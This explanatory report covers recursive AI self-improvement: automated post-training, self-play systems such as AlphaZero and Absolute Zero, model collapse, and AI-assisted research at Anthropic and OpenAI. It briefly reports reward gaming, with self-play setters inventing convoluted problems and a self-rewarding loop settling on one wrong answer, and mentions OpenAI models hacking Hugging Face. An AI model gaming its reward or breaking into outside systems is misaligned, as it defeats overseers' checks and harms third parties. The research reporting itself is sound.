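The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth of about 4,000. That is a strong result for an unattended system, but its score rose by only 0.06, and each of the last two rounds added 0.01. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* calls the improvement modest. The system also checked the contest scores after every round, so a little of the gain may come from choosing entries that scored well by chance, though human contestants could do the same.

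The internal test score jumped in round 3 because the agents had found data that made the model much better at the test's equation puzzles, where its score rose from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the contest score hardly moved. For round 4, the system stopped trying to raise the internal score and looked for changes that might lower it while helping in the contest.

Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery because the system changed its idea of what counted as evidence. That seems generous, since people had already told the planning agent, in its permanent instructions, to trust the contest score and watch the gap between the two. The agent still had to work out which gains were misleading and what to do about them. The researchers acknowledge that they ran the campaign only once.

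Every round restarted from the original code and carried over only the plan, so the process was not recursive in the way that SEAL is. The Nemotron model learned to solve puzzles but did none of the research.

### Why changing weights is slower than editing a program

An edit to an agent program takes minutes to test, but testing a new mix of training data requires training a model on it. The time this takes depends on the amount of training as well as the size of the model. SEAL could test an edit to a seven-billion-weight model in half a minute because it trained on a single passage. Shi and colleagues say in one place that their trials take hours or days, and in another that they take several weeks. They estimate very roughly that a trial costs a thousand times as much as one in research on models the size of GPT-2.

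Having to repeat trials makes this worse. Suppose a model's score varies by chance from run to run, with a standard deviation of about one point, and a change improves the average score by one point. The difference between the average of *n* runs with the change and the average of *n* runs without it has a standard error of √(2/*n*) points. The gain is twice that error when *n* is 8, which takes 16 runs in all.

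| Length of one trial | Trials in 30 days, one after another | Time for 16 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds (SEAL) | 86,400 | 8 minutes |
| 5 minutes (Karpathy's autoresearch) | 8,640 | 80 minutes |
| 10 hours (a full PostTrainBench run) | 72 | 6.7 days |
| 2 weeks (a long training run) | 2 | 32 weeks |

A company with 16 times the chips can run the 16 trials side by side. But agents can build on a result only after the trial has finished, so extra chips don't shorten the wait between rounds. The Amazon system completed only four rounds in several weeks.

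Testing ideas on a small scale first saves time but can mislead, as SEAL's results show. GPT-4.1's statements were better training material than those the untrained Qwen model wrote for itself when the experiment used one passage at a time (46.3% to 39.7%), but slightly worse when it used 200 passages (39.4% to 41.0%). Someone who had tested only single passages would have picked the worse data for the larger job. The two set-ups also divided the text differently, which may explain part of the reversal, but small and large experiments often differ in details like this.

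A deployed model has no normal way to change its own weights. It runs on servers that load the weights from a file and use them to produce text for many customers at once. The agent program can carry out the model's commands on another machine, but that machine usually has no copy of the weights. When Claude trains Qwen3-4B, it works on a file that anyone can download. To train itself, Claude would need its own weights, suitable training code and far more memory than it takes to run the model, and someone would then have to put the new version into service. A developer could allow and provide all of this, so the barriers are permission and cost.

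### Models of frontier size

Amazon's group also ran its system on Nemotron models with 120 and 550 billion weights. The agents completed the whole process, from data to finished model, but Shi and colleagues do not claim that the results were good, because they had no human work to compare them with. The public evidence that agents can post-train about as well as people is therefore limited to models of up to 30 billion weights, and comes mostly from models of 4 billion or less. Those experiments also target a few tests with clear scores, whereas post-training a leading model has to improve many abilities at once without damaging others.

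Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AIs generating better and better AIs by themselves is "nonsense". He thinks a system would have to improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. Most definitions of recursive self-improvement don't require better hardware, and a system could improve for some time on the chips it already has. Round 3 of the Amazon experiment gives some support to his point about testing, because a large gain on the internal test barely carried over outside it.

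In most of this work, the agent that does the training stays the same while another model improves. Some researchers have begun to train that agent itself. According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), earlier systems mostly gave agents a better workflow, while RSI-Dojo produces practice tasks that a model can use to learn how to do post-training. *RSI-Prime* fine-tunes GLM-5.3 for the same purpose, then tests how well it can train Qwen3-4B. A higher score would show that GLM-5.3 had become better at training a small model, but not that it could train a better GLM.

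## Improving without outside data: self-play and self-made tasks

SEAL's model learned from passages and questions that people had supplied, and the agents in PostTrainBench could look for training examples on the internet. Withholding such material should stop improvement in systems that need it, but some systems can improve without it. In 2017, game-playing programs became far stronger than any human by playing against themselves, a method researchers call self-play. Language models now do something similar with problems they set for themselves.

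### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo had first learned from the games of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) then introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It started with random weights and played random moves at first.

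AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. A search then uses the network to explore how the game might continue. It runs 1,600 simulations for each move, in about 0.4 seconds, and usually finds a better move than the network would pick alone. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program plays games against itself, using the search to choose every move.
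2. The rules of Go determine who won each game.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the real results.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

For each position, training tries to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*ₐ ln *p*ₐ

Here *z* is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, and *v* is the network's estimate of *z*. For each move *a*, *πₐ* is the probability from the search and *pₐ* is the probability from the network. The first term is large when the network predicts the wrong winner, and the second is large when the network gives a low probability to a move that the search gave a high probability. The full formula has a third term, which keeps the weights small.

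The loop works because the network plays much better with search than without it. The final version was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Training gives the network some of the strength that search adds, which makes the next search stronger.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was better than the version that had beaten Lee, which had taken months to train. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master, which had first learned from human games, by 89 to 11. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attributed the result to the program no longer being constrained by the limits of human knowledge.

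In one experiment, the researchers compared a self-trained program with the same kind of network trained on human games. The network trained on human games was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-trained program was beating it within a day.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Their program, AlphaZero, overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo after less than two. In a hundred games against Stockfish, it won 28 and drew the rest.

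AlphaZero needed only hours because it had a huge amount of hardware. It generated its own games, rather than using human data, on 5,000 of Google's AI chips and trained its network on another 64. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip.

A program can learn board games through self-play because the games have exact rules. The rules determine which moves are legal, what the board looks like after each move, and who has won. A computer can produce any number of games and label each result correctly, and its practice games are the same as real ones. Drug research has no such rules. A program could simulate a clinical trial using its own model of the human body, but it would mostly learn how that model behaves.

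AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero also changed only their weights. People designed the search and the training method, and these stayed the same throughout.

### Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own problems

A language model has no single game to play, so it needs another source of problems with checkable answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses programming. One model both sets the problems and solves them, and a code runner checks the answers by executing Python programs.

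Every problem comes from a program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the program adds up the digits of a number, so that 47 gives 11. The model can then practise three kinds of task:

- It sees the program and the input 47, and has to predict the output.
- It sees the program and the output 11, and has to find an input that produces it. The code runner would also accept 29.
- It sees several pairs of inputs and outputs, and has to write a program that fits them and further pairs that it hasn't seen.

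To set a problem, the model writes a program and an input. The code runner executes the program on that input twice and discards the program if it crashes or the two outputs differ. The model doesn't have to supply the answer, because the code runner computes it.

The model then tries to solve the problem several times. As a solver, it earns a reward for each correct answer. As a setter, it earns 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeeded, but nothing if all of them succeeded or all failed. A problem that the model solves a quarter of the time earns the setter 0.75. Training adjusts the model's weights to favour the outputs that earned more reward, which is called reinforcement learning.

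The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it. The table gives each model's average score across coding and mathematics tests.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |

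The middle-sized Qwen model beat the best comparable model trained on problems from people, which scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 of them. Llama did slightly worse than a version trained on problems from people, which scored 20.5. Some of the tests are also very small. On one year's thirty problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, the middle-sized model's score rose from 6.7% to 20%, or from two problems to six.

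The Qwen and Llama models that Zhao and colleagues trained with what they call "zero data" had already learned from a vast body of human text and code, so self-play didn't have to teach them Python, English or arithmetic. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, started with only the rules of Go.

The mathematics results suggest that the earlier learning mattered a lot. The middle-sized model practised only on code, yet its mathematics score rose by 15 points and its coding score by five. It can't have learned much new mathematics from programs like the digit example, so the training probably made it better at using what it already knew. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites earlier evidence for this, showing that reinforcement learning with checkable answers mainly strengthened lines of reasoning the original model could already produce.

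In Absolute Zero, the model also learns to set better problems, which is the part most like recursive self-improvement, but this contributed fairly little. In a test with the ordinary Qwen2.5 model, which started at 39.8, training it only to solve problems raised the score to 45.4. Training it to set them as well raised the score to 46.8.

### Whether the gains continue

Most models that set their own problems stop improving after a few rounds, even though in principle they never run out of problems. *J-Zero* (2026) reports that two earlier systems, R-Zero and G-Zero, did best after their second round and then got worse. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reports that a related method gained little after the third of six rounds, and concludes that self-play "cannot bootstrap infinitely".

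One cause is that the setter learns to game its reward. It gets more reward for hard problems, and the easiest way to make a problem hard is to make it convoluted. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, saw this in a long run with mathematical theorems. Eventually more than 80% of the invented theorems had conclusions that strung several alternatives together with "or", and solving them did little to help the model with ordinary mathematics.

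Repetition is another cause. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a "diversity illusion", in which new problems look different from old ones but require the same skills. The setter can also repeat kinds of problem from several rounds earlier, because the system compares each new problem only with others in the same batch.

Bailey and colleagues got much further by giving the setter theorems to work toward. They began with 3,323 theorems, mostly human mathematics problems translated into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. For each theorem that the solver couldn't yet prove, the setter wrote an easier, related one. For a theorem about the sides of a triangle, for instance, it wrote a version that assumed which side was longest, which is one of the cases a full proof has to cover. A third copy of the model, the guide, scored each easier theorem for relevance and simplicity.

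After 200 rounds of self-play, a model with seven billion weights had proved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion. This comparison favours the small model, which trained on these theorems and had eight attempts at each in every round, while the large model had four attempts at each in total. In a fairer comparison, with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems, Bailey and colleagues estimate that the share of theorems proved would eventually level off about 7% higher with self-play. They fitted a curve that always levels off, so their estimate can't show whether progress would have continued without limit.

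This system also had more outside help than Absolute Zero. People wrote the original problems, an OpenAI model removed the faulty ones, and another supplied 2,048 examples of how the guide should format its scores. The researchers read the invented theorems during a long trial run and rewrote the guide's instructions whenever they noticed a new kind of flaw.

J-Zero improved in all ten rounds of its run, gaining 9.5 points on tasks with checkable answers and 11.2 on tasks without them. It lasted longer than R-Zero and G-Zero, but the run ended because its budget ran out, so nobody knows when J-Zero would have levelled off.

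Other new systems have gained less. *GameSmith* (2026) has models play machine-invented games scored by software. After an earlier stage of training on those games, self-play raised one model's average on 13 tests from 62.5% to 64.9% and another's by only 0.3 points. Outside text can help a system keep improving when it would otherwise have stalled. *SPADE* (2026) mentions PasoDoble, a system that draws its problems from ordinary training text and kept improving after R-Zero had levelled off.

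*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) gives some theoretical reason for optimism. Chen and Li represent mathematics as a network that links related theorems. They prove that if the network is well connected, a system that keeps moving from proved theorems to neighbouring ones can increase its number of proved theorems exponentially. But most of these theorems could be trivial variations, and Chen and Li discuss the tendency of such systems to produce needlessly complicated theorems.

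### Model collapse

Self-play trains a model on its own output, which can also make the model worse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described "model collapse" after training a series of models, each on text from the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and the output eventually became repetitive or meaningless.

Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose an unusual expression occurs in one sentence out of a thousand, and the next model learns from 2,000 sentences. The chance that none of them contains the expression is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. If that happens, the next model doesn't learn the expression and is unlikely to produce it for later models to learn from. Common expressions survive, so each generation uses a slightly narrower range of expressions than the last.

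Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that this depends on throwing the old data away. When they added each generation's output to the original human text, the models did not collapse. In the example, the original sentences would still contain the expression, so every later model could learn it. A sealed system that keeps a copy of its original training data can therefore avoid this kind of decline, although the copy adds no new information.

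Another defence in self-play is to check new data before training on it. AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of its own games without collapsing, because the rules of Go correctly determined the winner of each one. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a check matters for language models. They used a loop like Absolute Zero's, in which a model writes short Python programs and learns to predict what they print. A filter admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice.

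The model's accuracy rose from 14% to about 70% with the filter but fell below 1% without it, even when the reward for each answer came from running the program. Without the filter, the model had begun to write programs whose output varied from one run to the next, for example because it depended on the order in which Python stored some items. No answer to such a problem is reliably correct, so the model learns nothing useful from training on it.

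Pu and colleagues also tested a leaky filter in a version of the loop that rewarded the model for agreeing with itself. When the filter let through 5% of the bad programs, the reward already began to rise well above the model's real accuracy on its training problems. Accuracy on separate test problems didn't collapse until the leak reached about 40%, so someone watching only the test score would have noticed the damage late.

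The filter prevented collapse, but Pu and colleagues found that improvement reached a ceiling even in the stable runs. They attribute this to the model's limited ability to invent new problems.

### When the checker is the model itself

All of these loops rely on answers being easier to check than to produce. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work by hand, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a model may need hundreds of attempts to find a proof that Lean can check in seconds. The model can then learn from the rare successes without anyone showing it how to succeed.

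Many tasks have no such checker. No program can tell whether an essay is persuasive or advice is wise. In 2024 Weizhe Yuan and colleagues proposed self-rewarding language models. Such a model writes several answers to a request, grades them itself, and trains on comparisons between the better and worse ones. They hope the model will get better at judging answers as well as writing them.

A model can improve by judging its own answers if it is better at recognising a good answer than at writing one. People often find it easier to notice that an argument is weak than to write a strong one. But if the model can't recognise a claim as false, it may both write the claim and approve it.

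Instead of using a judge, some systems have the model answer the same question several times and reward each answer more if other answers match it. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, independently on each attempt. The majority of five attempts will then be right about 68% of the time, which makes it a better training target than a single answer. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, and training on it reinforces the mistake.

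In the experiment by Pu and colleagues, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as using real answers when the filter was on, with an accuracy of 67% compared with 71%. Without the filter, the model learned within about 200 steps to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned nearly the maximum reward. In this case, filtering for problems with definite answers mattered more than knowing the answers.

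J-Zero tries to keep the judge ahead of the solver. Part of the judge's training teaches it to prefer answers that the model built up by splitting a task into smaller ones, which can be better than anything the model would write in one go. Removing this part of the training lowered the score by 1.6 points. AlphaGo Zero also used extra computation, in its search, to produce better moves for the network to copy. But J-Zero has no fixed rule for checking whether the built-up answer is better, whereas the rules of Go determine who won.

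### What computation can and cannot find out

A simple argument from information theory seems to show that a system without outside data can't learn anything. Let *X* be a fact about the world, *D* everything the system has stored, and *f*(*D*) the result of any computation on it. Then

*I*(*X*; *f*(*D*)) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The rule, called the data-processing inequality, says that computing can't add information about *X* that wasn't already in *D*. If someone tosses a coin in another building and *D* contains no trace of the result, no amount of computing will improve on a 50% guess.

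The rule is correct, but it ignores the computation needed to work out what information implies. By that measure, anyone who knows the rules of chess already knows the best move in every position, and anyone who knows the number 8,051 already knows its factors. A real system has to work these things out, and may become much more capable by doing so. AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and still needed billions of calculations to play well.

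Writing a faster sorting routine is this kind of problem. A simple routine that compares every item in a list with every other needs 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 items. A better one, which splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results, needs about 10,000. A sealed system could discover this method without having seen it. It could generate thousands of random lists, check that each result is in order and contains the same items, and time both routines on its own chip. Outside data would matter only for final tuning. For example, a different routine might be faster if users' lists were usually almost in order already.

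The boiling point of a new compound is harder to find. The system could look for a pattern in the boiling points it has. Hexane, heptane and octane, whose molecules are chains of six, seven and eight carbon atoms, boil at 68.7, 98.4 and 125.7 °C. The gaps between them are 29.7 and 27.3 degrees. If the next gap shrinks by the same amount, nonane, with nine carbon atoms, should boil at 150.6 °C. The measured value is 150.8 °C.

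The same approach can fail badly. Hydrogen's compounds with tellurium, selenium and sulphur boil at about −2, −41 and −60 °C. Oxygen comes next in the series, so the pattern suggests that water should boil far below zero. It boils at 100 °C because its molecules attract one another unusually strongly. A system that knew only the pattern would have had no sign that its prediction was wrong.

A system that also knew quantum physics could do better, because the laws of physics determine a compound's boiling point. But an exact calculation takes far too much computation for most compounds, so chemists use approximations and compare them with measurements to learn which to trust. The sealed system can produce a good estimate, and more computing power may improve it. But it can't check its estimate for an unusual compound without a measurement, whereas it can test a sorting routine any number of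 times.

### Which improvements a data limit would slow

Limiting outside data would do little to slow improvements that a system can check with what it already has, such as faster programs, better play in games with fixed rules, and proofs in a language like Lean. The main limits on these improvements are computing power and the supply of useful new problems, which may run out after a few rounds if the problem generator is poor.

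Much of AI research also belongs in this group. Nobody knows in advance whether a new optimiser will train a model faster, but a system can find out by training one model with the old optimiser and one with the new on its own chips, then testing both on stored text. Each experiment gives the system new information from inside the closed environment. Limiting the system's data would therefore not prevent most of the improvements to training code described earlier if it still had plenty of compute for experiments.

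Improvements that depend on human judgment would slow down more. A model can grade its own answers for helpfulness for a while, but it can't detect when its grades stop matching users' preferences. New ratings from people would correct this, but old ones would become less useful as the model's answers changed.

The limit would matter most for knowledge of the outside world. A model can't work out yesterday's news, the habits of a new group of customers or the side effects of an untested drug. Its forecasts might still improve for some time, because it could get better at reasoning from what it has stored, but it couldn't tell which were wrong.

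The effect of a data limit also depends on when it starts. Withholding human text from a language model before its first training would leave it with almost nothing to build on. Every language model in this section had already learned from human text, and cutting off new data afterwards would not remove what it had learned.

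## AI doing the research at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both use their models to help develop the next ones. This is the largest working case of AI improving AI, and one of the least restricted. The models can work on a leading company's own software and training runs, though people still set the goals and check the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had up to October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. Some of Anthropic's own figures are much larger multiples, but those are based on lines of code or employees' estimates of their own output.

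### Code and productivity at Anthropic

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders had cited figures of 90% or more, which included scripts and experimental code. The company considers the 80% figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and some of the other lines came from automatic tools rather than people.

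The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day hardly changed from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

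The company also polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

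METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, which the company had used in a report on the risks of its models. METR thought the survey offered little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

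Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who supervised it estimated that a person would have needed four years. Engineers had presumably put this work off because other things mattered more, so four years of it is worth less to the company than four years of its usual work.

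Another example is closer to the main work of building models. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the one that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the June report a "bait and switch", according to Tom's Hardware, because Anthropic had shown faster coding under human direction, not a system that improves itself. Tom's Hardware also noted that Anthropic didn't break down how much recent progress came from AI's help and how much from computing power, data or human research. Marcus is right that this isn't recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, and Anthropic said it had not reached that point.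 The missing breakdown is the more serious problem, because AI progress could speed up a good deal while people still direct the work.

### An experiment with a known score

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal and the measure of success, as in the test where it made training code 52 times faster. Anthropic gave it more freedom in an experiment published in April 2026. A group of Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one.

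The score was the share of a performance gap that a method could close:

share closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that closed half the gap would score 70%.

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

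The agents had much more time than the people. Two researchers working normal hours put in about 80 hours in a week, a tenth of the agents' 800. But the agents' time cost $18,000, or about $22 an hour, so a company could easily afford to give agents that advantage every time.

Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it uses in production. The company describes the project as open-ended research, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists it among tasks with an automatic score. The agents could choose their methods but did not have to decide what would count as success, which is often the harder part of research.

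### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in the middle of an investigation. It took sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on problems such as a training run that kept crashing. In each session, it found a point where the researcher had chosen an unhelpful direction. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which had access to the session's outcome, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice.

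Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice in 51% of these 129 moments, and Mythos Preview beat it in 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the human's choice left room for improvement, which makes any sensible alternative look good. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

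Together, the two results show how far Claude was from replacing the researcher. Suppose the human chooses badly in a fraction *b* of all moments. If Claude made every choice instead, its choice would be the better one in a share of roughly

0.64*b* + 0.20(1 − *b*)

With *b* = 0.2, this is about 29%. The human would have to choose badly about two thirds of the time for Claude's choice to be better in half of all moments. Researchers could still gain a lot by asking Claude for suggestions, as long as they could recognize the bad ones and ignore them.

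Comparing the models with each other is more useful, because they all faced the same 129 moments. Mythos Preview won about 17 more of them than Opus 4.5 did, which suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, although another Claude model did the judging.

### Two research questions without a fixed score

Kirgis and colleagues tested judgement more directly by giving agents research questions from papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not have found the answers on the internet or learned them in training. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

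One question was about the characters that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect that a table of data differs from the patterns a model has learned. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days through an agent program called OpenClaw. It had $3,000 to run the model, separate credits for GPU experiments, its own computer and full web access.

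The authors rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the paper on tables a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. For the second paper, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors who graded it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable drafts.

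The agents did not persist with good ideas. The agent working on the personas question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours because of small, inconclusive experiments, and neither changed course much afterwards. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent and already had web access, so a larger budget or more web access would not have helped.

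The agents had to submit their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the human authors found later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of looking for a better approach.

If AI can recognise good research more reliably than it can produce it, a developer could use its reviews as a training signal, much as self-play uses the rules of a game. But Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything, because both papers were poor.

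Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. But when the researchers repeated one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent program, nearly all the same failures appeared. Both companies have released stronger models since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

They also acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and that most progress is incremental, with a company scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, agents that could not write a publishable paper might still speed up most of the work that improves models.

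### How much of the work Claude leads

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed in September 2026 regularly publishing figures on how AI companies develop their models. One of them, the R&D Automation Index, tracks how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved.

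According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at level AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. It sorted them into 542 categories, some nested within others. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work, and that no standard method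 exists for comparing companies, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

Even if the ratings are right, the index doesn't measure speed. If the tasks that Claude leads once took 26% of everyone's time and now take none, and everything else takes as long as before, the company would finish the same work in 74% of the time, or about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because people still supervise those tasks, or larger, because Claude also helps with most of the others.

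The rise from under 1% to 26% may also make the change look more sudden than it was. A task counts as AI-led only once Claude can do most of it, so a modest improvement in the model could move many tasks into that category at about the same time.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's trend and projected that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to hand over as the first quarter of tasks. The work that Claude doesn't yet lead probably includes more decisions about which problems to pursue, and agents handled those decisions badly in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

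### OpenAI's research intern

In an update on automating research in early September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and decide what to work on. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI also said it had paused some training after its models hacked the startup Hugging Face.

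In July, OpenAI had also said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. If true, this would be a clear case of a leading company using one model to help make another. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card, the technical document published with the release, does not mention Sol's contribution.

The company's next target is an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

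### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

The published multiples for Anthropic differ so much because they measure different things.

| What it measures | Multiple | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 | April to June 2026 |
| Research staff's median estimate of their output, compared with having no AI | 4 | March 2026 |
| Staff estimates in informal polls about the best internal model | about 12 | October 2026 |
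| Growth in benchmark scores, compared with the rate before October 2025 | 1.9 | October 2025 to October 2026 |

Building a better model takes more than code. Someone also has to choose the experiments, find chips to run them on and interpret the results. If people write eight times as much code but still choose and interpret experiments at the old speed, much of the extra code will sit unused until they can get to it or go into less important projects.

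Code review, in which engineers read each other's changes before merging them, has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If a change used to take four hours to write and one to review, and Claude cuts the writing to six minutes, an engineer can finish about four and a half times as many changes. But the engineer now spends about nine tenths of the time reviewing, so even faster writing would hardly help.

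Anthropic has tried to relieve the bottleneck with a Claude model that checks every proposed change. The company estimates that this model would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People had missed those bugs, so the model is a useful addition to human review, but on its own it would have let the other two thirds through.

Choosing problems has become harder too. Anthropic says that work with Claude has produced far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Running an experiment now takes almost none of a researcher's time, but it still takes computing power, so two researchers who share the same chips can't both run four times as many experiments.

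In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that an eightfold rise in code still implies a substantial gain in productivity. According to METR's *Notes*, he concluded that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa says that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no person besides him did.

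A simple model from economics shows how such a number can arise. Suppose a researcher's output is

*Y* = *C*ˢ × *N*¹⁻ˢ

where *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of other work, and *s* is the share of time that the researcher spends on coding. In this model the best division of time stays the same however fast coding becomes. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the researcher produces eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, and output rises by a factor of 8ˢ.

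Output rises 2.8-fold if coding took up half of the working time, twofold if it took up a third, and only 1.5-fold if it took up a fifth. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much of the job was coding to begin with. It also depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work, for example by testing ten options automatically instead of thinking hard about which one to try.

A commenter on Kwa's post considered the case where every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, so that extra code can't make up for missing other work. A researcher who spent half their time on other work could then at most double their code output, even if coding took no time. An eightfold rise would be impossible for that researcher unless most of the new code contributed nothing to the projects. Another reader described this kind of waste, saying that faster coding had let people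 test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

The argument also applies only to individuals. A company whose researchers all become twice as productive may progress less than twice as fast, because they compete for the same chips and reviewers and may duplicate one another's work.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

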